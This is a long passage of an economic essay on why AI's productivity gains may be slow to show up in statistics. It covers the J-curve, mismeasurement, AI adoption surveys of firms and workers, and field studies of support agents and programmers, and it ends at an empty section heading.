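Weak productivity figures can have several causes, and only some of them mean that the gains are still to come. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) described four in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*:

1. **Slow complementary investment.** Firms need new processes, skills, data and organisation before the technology pays off, and these take years to build.
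2. **Mismeasurement.** The gains exist, but official statistics miss them.
3. **Gains offset by losses elsewhere.** If one online shop uses AI to win customers from another, sales per worker rise at the first and fall at the second.
4. **False hopes.** The technology matters less than people expected.

They thought slow investment was probably the largest cause. Brynjolfsson had drawn up a similar list for computers in 1993. According to *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banks, instead of false hopes his list had mismanagement, meaning that computers were useful but managers used them badly.

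All four could be partly true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Slow complementary investment | Firms that reorganise around AI pull ahead of firms that only buy it, and early adopters improve with time |
| Mismeasurement | Better statistics show faster growth, and the correction is larger now than in earlier decades |
| Gains offset elsewhere | Adopters gain, their competitors lose about as much, and industry totals barely change |
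| False hopes | AI saves little time, even at firms that have used it for years |

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in measured productivity growth only if the statistics miss more growth than they used to. If they miss half a percentage point every year, growth is higher than reported, but it slows or accelerates by the same amount as the reported figures.

### The productivity J-curve

Slow investment can itself cause mismeasurement. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff and redesign its work. This creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, but accountants and statisticians treat much of the spending as an ordinary running cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

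The first version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) gives the example of a company that wants its customers to order online. It has to develop the software, hire different people and teach customers to use the new system. In the meantime it has fewer resources for making things to sell, and most of what it is building does not appear on its balance sheet.

This leads to two errors in measured productivity, which work in opposite directions. The redesign is a valuable product that statisticians leave out of output, so productivity looks too low while the work is going on. Later, the new processes help to produce goods, but statisticians leave them out of the capital stock. The firm then seems to produce more from the same inputs, so its TFP looks too high. In terms of growth rates:

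measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (intangible capital's share of output × growth in intangible capital) − (intangible investment's share of output × growth in intangible investment)

Capital's share here means the income it earns, as a fraction of output. Both terms cover only what statisticians fail to record.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and 5 of them then spend a year redesigning the company's processes. Recorded output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls 5%. But if the redesign is worth 5 units, true output is still 100.

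Now suppose that five people working on the redesign for a year add 1 unit to output in every later year. The company doubles the team to ten for two years, cuts it back to five, and then returns everyone to production.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Recorded output | Output including redesign | Recorded growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0.0% |
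| 2 | 10 | 91 | 101 | −4.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 93 | 103 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 6.0% | 1.0% |

Recorded output falls and then rises above its starting point, like the letter J. In year 4 it rises by 7 units, but 5 of those come from people returning to production and only 2 from better processes.

Official TFP is even more misleading. By year 5 the same 100 workers produce 6% more, but the extra 6 units a year are a return on the 30 units' worth of work the company invested in the redesign. When that capital is counted as an input, TFP has not grown. A statistician who didn't know about the redesign would count the whole 6% as TFP growth.

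The error in growth rates disappears once the investment becomes steady. If a company always has ten people updating its processes, its recorded output is too low by about the same proportion each year.

### How large the effect was for computers

Nobody records intangible investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If investors value a firm with $1 million of software at $10 million more than a similar firm without it, the other $9 million may reflect training and processes that accompanied the software. A 2002 study they cite found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a wide margin of error.

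The published version of "The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that US total factor productivity (TFP) was 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017 when intangibles related to computer hardware and software are included. The 2018 version put the gap at 22%, most of it from software, so the result depends a lot on the assumptions. In the 2018 version, software investment was still growing quickly, which held down measured productivity growth. Hardware investment had slowed, which was already making measured growth about 0.2 percentage points a year too high.

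Yet the correction did not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, it raised estimated annual TFP growth from 0.40% to 0.85% for 2005–2017, but from 1.63% to 2.53% for 1995–2004. This made the slowdown larger, because the statistics had understated growth by more during the earlier boom.

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*. They found that official figures understated American TFP growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, mainly because of software. The errors were much smaller in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that American firms bear most of the cost of developing new software, and that firms in continental Europe and Japan are more reluctant to reorganise.

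Both studies assume that share prices are right. A technology company's shares may be expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and this method would count the extra value as intangible capital in either case. The method therefore can't help show whether AI companies deserve their valuations.

### American factories that adopted AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies AI in manufacturing, in work done with the US Census Bureau. It uses a 2021 survey of factories, and separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms to compare the same firm before and after it adopted AI. The AI was of an older kind, such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail. About 23% of factories used such AI in 2021.

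They combined the answers on AI use into an index and estimated the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher, a substantial but not extreme difference. They did this in three ways:

- **Comparing factories in 2021:** TFP was 1.33% lower at the heavier users, after adjusting for size, equipment, management and other technologies.
- **Comparing firms with themselves between 2012 and 2017:** performance fell by about 2%.
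- **Using differences in AI expertise:** TFP fell by about 44%.

The last estimate relies on whether factory managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Most had been hired before such skills mattered, so their expertise should affect productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies only to factories that adopted AI because they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These factories tended to have less digitised information, so their AI probably had less to learn from. McElheran and colleagues do not regard 44% as typical, and the smaller figures are a better guide to the average adopter.

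Firms that were using AI by 2017 and still in business in 2021 had grown faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker. Younger firms gained more than older ones. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets had smaller early losses.

Most of the losses were at factories at least 25 years old. After adopting AI, these factories tended to drop management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Dropping them accounts for roughly half of these factories' estimated productivity loss.

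The early losses seem to reflect real disruption, not just a statistical error. Factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. This supports the idea that gains arrive late because reorganising is difficult.

The evidence for the later recovery is weaker because it covers only firms that survived. If AI had driven the weakest adopters out of business, the rest would look better even if none had improved. The researchers also don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. The dip may well be shorter for frontier AI, because using a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a production line. But a firm that wants AI agents to run its purchasing or handle its insurance claims will probably face some of the same problems.

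### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Free and cheap AI services can make people better off without raising GDP, because GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Bounfour and colleagues note that GDP does not count the value of free software.

Suppose a family used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return and now gets equally good help from a free chatbot. Recorded spending on tax preparation falls by $300, although the family has the same return and $300 more to spend. GDP recovers if the family spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other work, but the family is better off whether or not that happens.

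Some benefits never appear in the productivity figures. If a chatbot saves a parent two hours of holiday planning, the figures miss it because GDP does not include the planning and statisticians do not count the parent's unpaid hours. Messer points out that AI also gives millions of people advice they could never get from a doctor, lawyer or tutor. Since these people were not paying for such advice before, a free answer does not change GDP.

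Brynjolfsson and others have proposed a supplementary measure called GDP-B, which counts benefits to consumers instead of what they pay. One way to estimate these benefits is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month.

The consumer surplus from AI could be large for users and still small compared with the economy. If it were worth $50 a month to each of 100 million Americans, the total would be $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of GDP. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. The benefit would have to be many times larger to turn weak growth into a boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that unmeasured consumer benefits and quality improvements are probably too small to explain the earlier productivity slowdown.

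### Can a delay explain away any disappointing figure?

The main weakness of the J-curve theory is that its supporters can fit it to almost any data. They can attribute weak productivity to firms still investing and strong productivity to that investment paying off. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues first presented their argument about AI, MIT IDE's *New Research Addresses AI-Productivity Paradox* (2018) summarised it as meaning that the recent slowdown "says nothing about future productivity growth".

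Weak productivity figures are only slight evidence against large gains from AI at first, but they become stronger evidence each year they persist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will bring large gains, and that if it does, the gains are equally likely to begin in any of the 20 years after ChatGPT's release. After four years without gains, the estimate should fall to about 55%. After ten years it should be 43%, and after fifteen, 27%.

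The theory also limits how much growth can be hidden. Messer puts business spending on generative AI at $30 billion to $40 billion in 2025. If every dollar came with $9 of unrecorded investment, the missing output would be about $315 billion, or 1% of US GDP. Since this spending grew from almost nothing in three years, official figures would have understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points. With $2 of unrecorded investment per dollar, the understatement would be less than 0.1 points. This rough calculation leaves out older kinds of AI and the data centres themselves, but it suggests that the J-curve could hide at most a modest improvement.

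Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a technology does not count as general-purpose at a given time unless investment in it creates substantial intangible capital. This is a real test in principle, but an overpriced technology would pass it easily if researchers measured intangible capital from share prices. It would be better to ask firms how many hours they spend on training and redesign, and then check whether those that spent more hours did better later.

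Messer, who founded an AI company, expects the gains to show up in the productivity data five to eight years after ChatGPT's release, between late 2027 and late 2030. Fortune (2026) reports a view that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of only three to five years would be a huge change. Messer's forecast can be checked much sooner, though either could be wrong.

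### Small gains rather than late ones

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) thinks the gains from AI will probably be small as well as late. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, he argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could mostly trust the results. A spreadsheet could contain a wrong number, but its arithmetic was reliable.

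AI can write a document or code, but its mistakes can look convincing. Whoever is responsible for the result has to check it, which often requires the same expertise as doing the work. Frey calls this the "verification tax". His example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found the errors.

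The net gain from AI is the time it saves on drafting minus the time people spend checking the draft. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and six to check one that AI drafts in minutes, she saves about four. If checking takes eleven hours, writing it herself would have been faster. Frey cites a study in which AI made customer support staff about 14% more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI. He attributes the difference largely to how easily people could check the results. But the programmers used early-2025 AI, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would do with current coding agents.

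Frey also somewhat overstates the contrast with computers, since people have always had to judge whether a website is reliable. He doubts that AI will match the computer boom, but AI could fall well short of that and still raise growth noticeably.

The best reply is that better ways of checking AI output are themselves a complementary investment. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that firms developing software are at the bottom of the J-curve because they have adopted AI tools faster than the precise specifications, testing and rules needed to use them well. The same could be true of law. If software could confirm that every case in a brief exists and supports the point it is cited for, checking might take two hours instead of six, which would raise the lawyer's total time saved from four hours to eight.

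Frey calls for audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards of care, and says AI's potential will remain limited until institutions catch up. His argument supports the view that gains will be late as much as the view that they will be small.

But checking AI's work may not get easier in every field. A programmer can run thousands of automatic tests, while a doctor may not learn for years whether a treatment was right. Frey also warns that firms may hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write first drafts. If they do, they will have fewer experts to check its work later, and the bottleneck could get worse.

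## How widely and how intensively AI is used

In November 2025 the consultancy McKinsey reported that 88% of firms used AI. The US Census Bureau's figure for March 2026 was roughly 17%, according to Baily and colleagues. Weak productivity figures are more worrying if 88% of firms already use AI than if 17% do, because it is then harder to argue that the gains are merely late.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

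The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American firms, 95% of which have fewer than 50 employees. McKinsey surveyed whoever was available to answer (a convenience sample), including many large corporations. Baily and colleagues think this difference probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys' results, because large firms use AI more.

Firm size explains less about AI adoption than one might expect. The table combines data on the size of American firms from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, with Census adoption rates from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The rates are averages of six surveys up to early October 2026.

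| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 41% |

About 23% of firms use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the rate to about 34%, which is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. No weighting by size can raise it above 41%, the rate among the largest firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where AI is most common, only 50% to 60% used it in the winter of 2025–26.

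The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers and how they interpret the question. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed senior executives and found that 78% of firms used AI, weighted by employment, compared with 32% in the Census survey with the same weighting. Allen suggests that executives may know more about their firm's use of AI, or may feel pressure to report some. Respondents' lack of knowledge can't explain much of the gap, because only 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of those firms had used it, the unweighted Census rate would have been below 30%.

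Other surveys fall between these extremes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 47% of American employees surveyed said their organisation had integrated AI tools, according to Human Progress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly*.

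Small changes in survey wording also affect estimates of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. About 10% said yes by late 2025, up from 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 17%. In manufacturing it more than doubled, presumably because many factories used AI in the office but not on the production line. Allen suspects that some respondents still have the narrower question in mind and leave out minor uses.

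### The newest figures for firms

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American businesses with employees used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Census data. In the same series, the share was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and about 19% in March, slightly more than the figure Baily and colleagues cite. Adoption has risen by nearly half in a year.

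The Census Bureau changed its wording again before the latest figures. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% in the first with the new wording, so the change seems to have had little effect.

Short-term movements in these data can mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which adoption by large companies seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, their rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. But adoption did not increase significantly between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By industry, about 40% of businesses in the information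 sector used AI in early May, compared with 14% in retail.

Payment records avoid the problem of what survey respondents mean by "use", but have their own bias. More than half of businesses had paid for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). These data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm.

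### How many workers use AI, and how often

In the Gallup survey, half of American workers had used AI at work, 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. The survey covered 23,717 employees in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, although Baily and colleagues date the 50% and 13% figures to the previous quarter. They also cite a Pew survey from September 2025 in which 21% of workers used AI for at least some of their work. Pew's figure may be lower partly because of its wording, as someone who once asked a chatbot to improve an email has used AI at work but might not say that AI does some of their work.

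The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have regularly surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. By May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI, up from 45% in the first survey, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, up from 33%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). However, a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall in use at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

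Allen reports how often workers in the Bick survey used generative AI for their jobs:

| Use at work | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| At least once in the previous week | 26.3% | 35.2% |
| Daily in the previous week | 9.1% | 12.0% |

Daily use of AI and use of any kind both grew by about a third, so the share of users who were daily users was about 29% in both years. Daily use grew because more people used AI, rather than because the typical user used it on more days.

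Even regular users of AI may spend little time with it. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29% used it for one to five hours. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared AI with computers and the internet. They modelled their questions on ones that US government interviewers had asked about computers since 1984, such as whether people used one for their job. They measured each technology's age from a starting date, which they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. For computers and AI, this was the release of the first mass-market product, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. For the internet, it was 1995, when it opened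 to commercial traffic.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of adults used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and computers reached 20% after three. Most of AI's lead over computers came from use outside work, where 34% of adults used AI, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. Use at work was similar, at 27% for AI after two years and 25% for computers after three.

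In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% for computers at the same point after their release. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that AI spread faster than computers even at work. It also revises the estimated share of adults using generative AI in late 2024 from about 40% to 45%.

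The choice of dates doesn't seem to favour AI over computers. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make computer adoption look slower.

The comparison leaves out the cost of getting started. In the early 1980s someone had to buy an expensive computer, and in the 1990s a household needed a modem and a subscription to get online. Most people who tried ChatGPT already had a suitable device and a connection. In 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. AI spread quickly partly because people had already spent four decades buying computers and phones and building networks. Other free online services, such as web search, would be a fairer comparison.

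Whether this is a flaw depends on what the comparison is for. Someone predicting how soon most people will use AI should count its low cost, because that speeds up adoption, but someone judging how useful AI is should not. An employer who bought a computer in 1984 presumably expected a substantial benefit, whereas a worker can try a chatbot for free and gain almost nothing from it. Bick and colleagues also warn that similar adoption at work doesn't imply equal benefits.

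Some claims about how fast AI use has spread rest on weaker data. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the share of Americans using ChatGPT weekly rose from 10% to 30% in about six months, starting just under two years after its release. But Bick and colleagues found that in late 2024, 19% of working-age adults had used ChatGPT in the previous week. Epoch AI's figure for about the same time is 10%, so part of the reported rise may come from how Epoch AI estimated its starting point.

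### The S-shaped curve

The share of people who use a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people know about the technology, speeds up as users show it to others, and levels off when few potential users are left. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

yearly increase in adoption = r × A × (1 − A/K)

A is the share of people who use the technology, K is the ceiling A will eventually reach, and r sets how fast A grows. Growth is fastest when A is half of K.

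It is hard to estimate K, the ceiling on adoption, from early data, even when adoption starts fast. In the Bick survey, use at work rose from 33% to 45% in 21 months. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 60% can both match these figures, though the lower ceiling would mean that four in ten workers never use AI at work. The curves stay within a percentage point of each other between the two survey dates, but by May 2031 the first reaches 78% of workers and the second 59%.

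Long-run comparisons often measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn reported an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Chatbots fit this trend, since people in most countries could use them within months. But the lag doesn't measure how widely a technology is used once it arrives, so a country where one office in a hundred uses AI counts as having adopted it.

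Countries also differ in how far AI spreads once it is available. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and within Europe. Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for an important share of these gaps. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

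### Many tasks, few of them universal

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each of nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for.

One study describes AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none was above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone used AI, such as computer research, people used it for different parts of the job.

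A job's exposure score does not always predict how many of its workers use AI. About 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, but only 17% of medical secretaries did, compared with the 61% commonly predicted. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably hold back people who handle sensitive records, while workers who decide how to do their jobs find more uses.

Age, education and sex explained little of why some workers used AI for more tasks than others doing similar work. Experience seemed to matter more, as people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. People whose jobs suited AI were also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues think that AI takes some effort to learn and that people then apply it more widely. If so, use will deepen as today's beginners gain experience. But enthusiasts may have started earlier, which would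 explain part of the pattern.

Firms' use is similarly narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. The most common was sales and marketing, where 52% of these firms used it. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of all firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so staff in some firms had evidently started using AI without the firm adopting it.

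### Use inside firms that pay for ChatGPT

Surveys rely on people's memory, while AI companies can measure use directly. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large employers. All five were OpenAI staff or paid contractors. They measured use in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces.

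Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from organisations that had joined by June 2025, whose output grew about fourfold. For every 100 units they produced at the start, they produced about 400 at the end, and organisations that joined later produced about 300.

This is the strongest evidence that use is deepening, but tokens are an imperfect measure because output would also rise if newer models wrote longer answers to the same questions. Growth accelerated in early 2026 for all customers, regardless of when they joined, so a product change may be part of the explanation. Ordinary ChatGPT use produced most of the tokens, so coding agents were not the main cause.

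These customers are also unusually large. Among listed American companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees and the median non-customer 424. Larger companies were more likely to subscribe but used ChatGPT less per employee. Within organisations, trainees and other early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, while executives sent fewer. Chatterji and colleagues could not count employees who never used ChatGPT, so their data can't show what share of each group uses it.

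### How much of the use is programming

Records from AI companies, such as those Anthropic publishes for its model Claude in its Economic Index, make AI use look concentrated in a few activities, including software. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the records, but 22% in the survey.

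Much of this difference seems to come from how companies label conversations. The labeling software usually doesn't know the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks for changes to a contract, the software may record "editing documents" rather than legal drafting. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations received an editing label, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs whose official task list includes editing. Designing computer systems is similarly over-represented.

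Programming could still take up a large share of use, as the records suggest. The survey counts a programmer once for each task, however often she uses AI for it, while the records count every conversation. If programmers use AI all day and other people use it twice a week, programming will make up a much larger share of conversations than programmers do of users.

People outside technical roles also use AI for technical work. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users did some technical digital work in a given week. Engineers and other technical practitioners made up only about 11% of users at the average firm, although many users' job titles were missing.

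### Faster in adoption, unproven in intensity

More people use AI than used computers or the internet when those technologies were equally new. There are no comparable figures to show whether they also use it more intensively, because Bick and colleagues had to write new questions about days and hours of use that the 1984 computer survey did not include.

On a rough comparison, generative AI was not clearly used more intensively in late 2024 than computers were in 1985. Bick and colleagues first estimated that people used generative AI during 1% to 5% of all American work hours in late 2024, and later widened the range to 1% to 7%. Paul David cited estimates that computers provided 4.9% of the services that firms got from their equipment in 1985, four years after the IBM PC came out. The two percentages measure different things, but neither technology seems to have taken over much of the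 work by then.

AI could soon be used more intensively than computers, because using it more often rarely requires new equipment. If the fourfold growth at OpenAI's existing customers reflects more work done with AI, and other firms follow, intensity is already rising quickly. But the share of users who use AI daily has held steady at 29%, which suggests that most workers had not changed their habits that much by late 2025.

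## What AI does to output in tasks, jobs and firms

Most people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the week, so its effect on their output depends on how much it helps in those hours. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues reviewed studies measuring this. Productivity rose by roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and by 15% to 30% in field experiments, where people do their normal jobs. The gains were generally smaller in natural experiments, which compare groups that happened to get AI at different times or not at all. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the results may not carry over to work that has vague goals and involves many people.

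### Support agents and programmers

The best-known field study is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which covers 5,172 customer support agents. The agents got an AI assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work* put the average gain at 14%, the figure that Frey cites, and the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant seems to have passed on the best agents' habits to the others, which would explain why the best gained so little. A later experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also suggests that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

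A support centre can't resolve more problems than its customers have. If every agent became 15% faster, the centre could handle the same number of problems with about 13% fewer hours. The firm would benefit from lower costs or shorter waiting times, but its sales might not change.

The largest early evidence on programmers comes from three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of its developers a tool that suggested code as they typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

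### Slower while feeling faster

Counts of completed tasks can mislead, because programmers with AI may split the same work into more pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial for METR, the AI evaluation organisation. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and they reported how long the task took. When allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

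The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, the slowdown that Frey cites. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes they examined, many of them specific to this kind of project. The participants knew their code unusually well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before.

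The slowdown result is now mostly out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were switching to coding agents. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI would save a programmer 80% of the time on ten tasks and 5% on ten others of the same length, the true average saving is 42.5%, but the trial will measure 5% if she submits only the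 second ten.

The blogger TFD (2026) used the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to estimate a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. The tasks they never submitted might therefore show much larger savings.

People who use AI for technical work report far larger gains. METR surveyed 349 of them in early 2026. The median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, but thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard may add little to her project, and she would not have built it without AI.

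The same problem affects estimates from records of AI use. METR examined how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026, and estimated that they completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast when they used it. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

Even the survey's more modest figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

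### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor at first and later mostly Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

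The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models and AI reviewers or from something unrelated to AI, so AI raised output to somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

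The lower figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two methods designed for cases where developers adopt at different dates gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer rose at least as fast as the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks suggest that the developers wrote more software, but they don't measure how useful it was.

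The main cost was in review. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company responded by automating much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
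| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But reverts are a crude measure, since they miss undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to change later. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports, however, that in the software vendor Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

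The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by an estimated 12% in older ones, a figure not clearly different from zero. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers were slower on large, mature projects when allowed to use AI.

The cost of the AI itself was modest. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. But the setting was unusually favourable, with a large AI budget and many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

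### From lines of code to downloads

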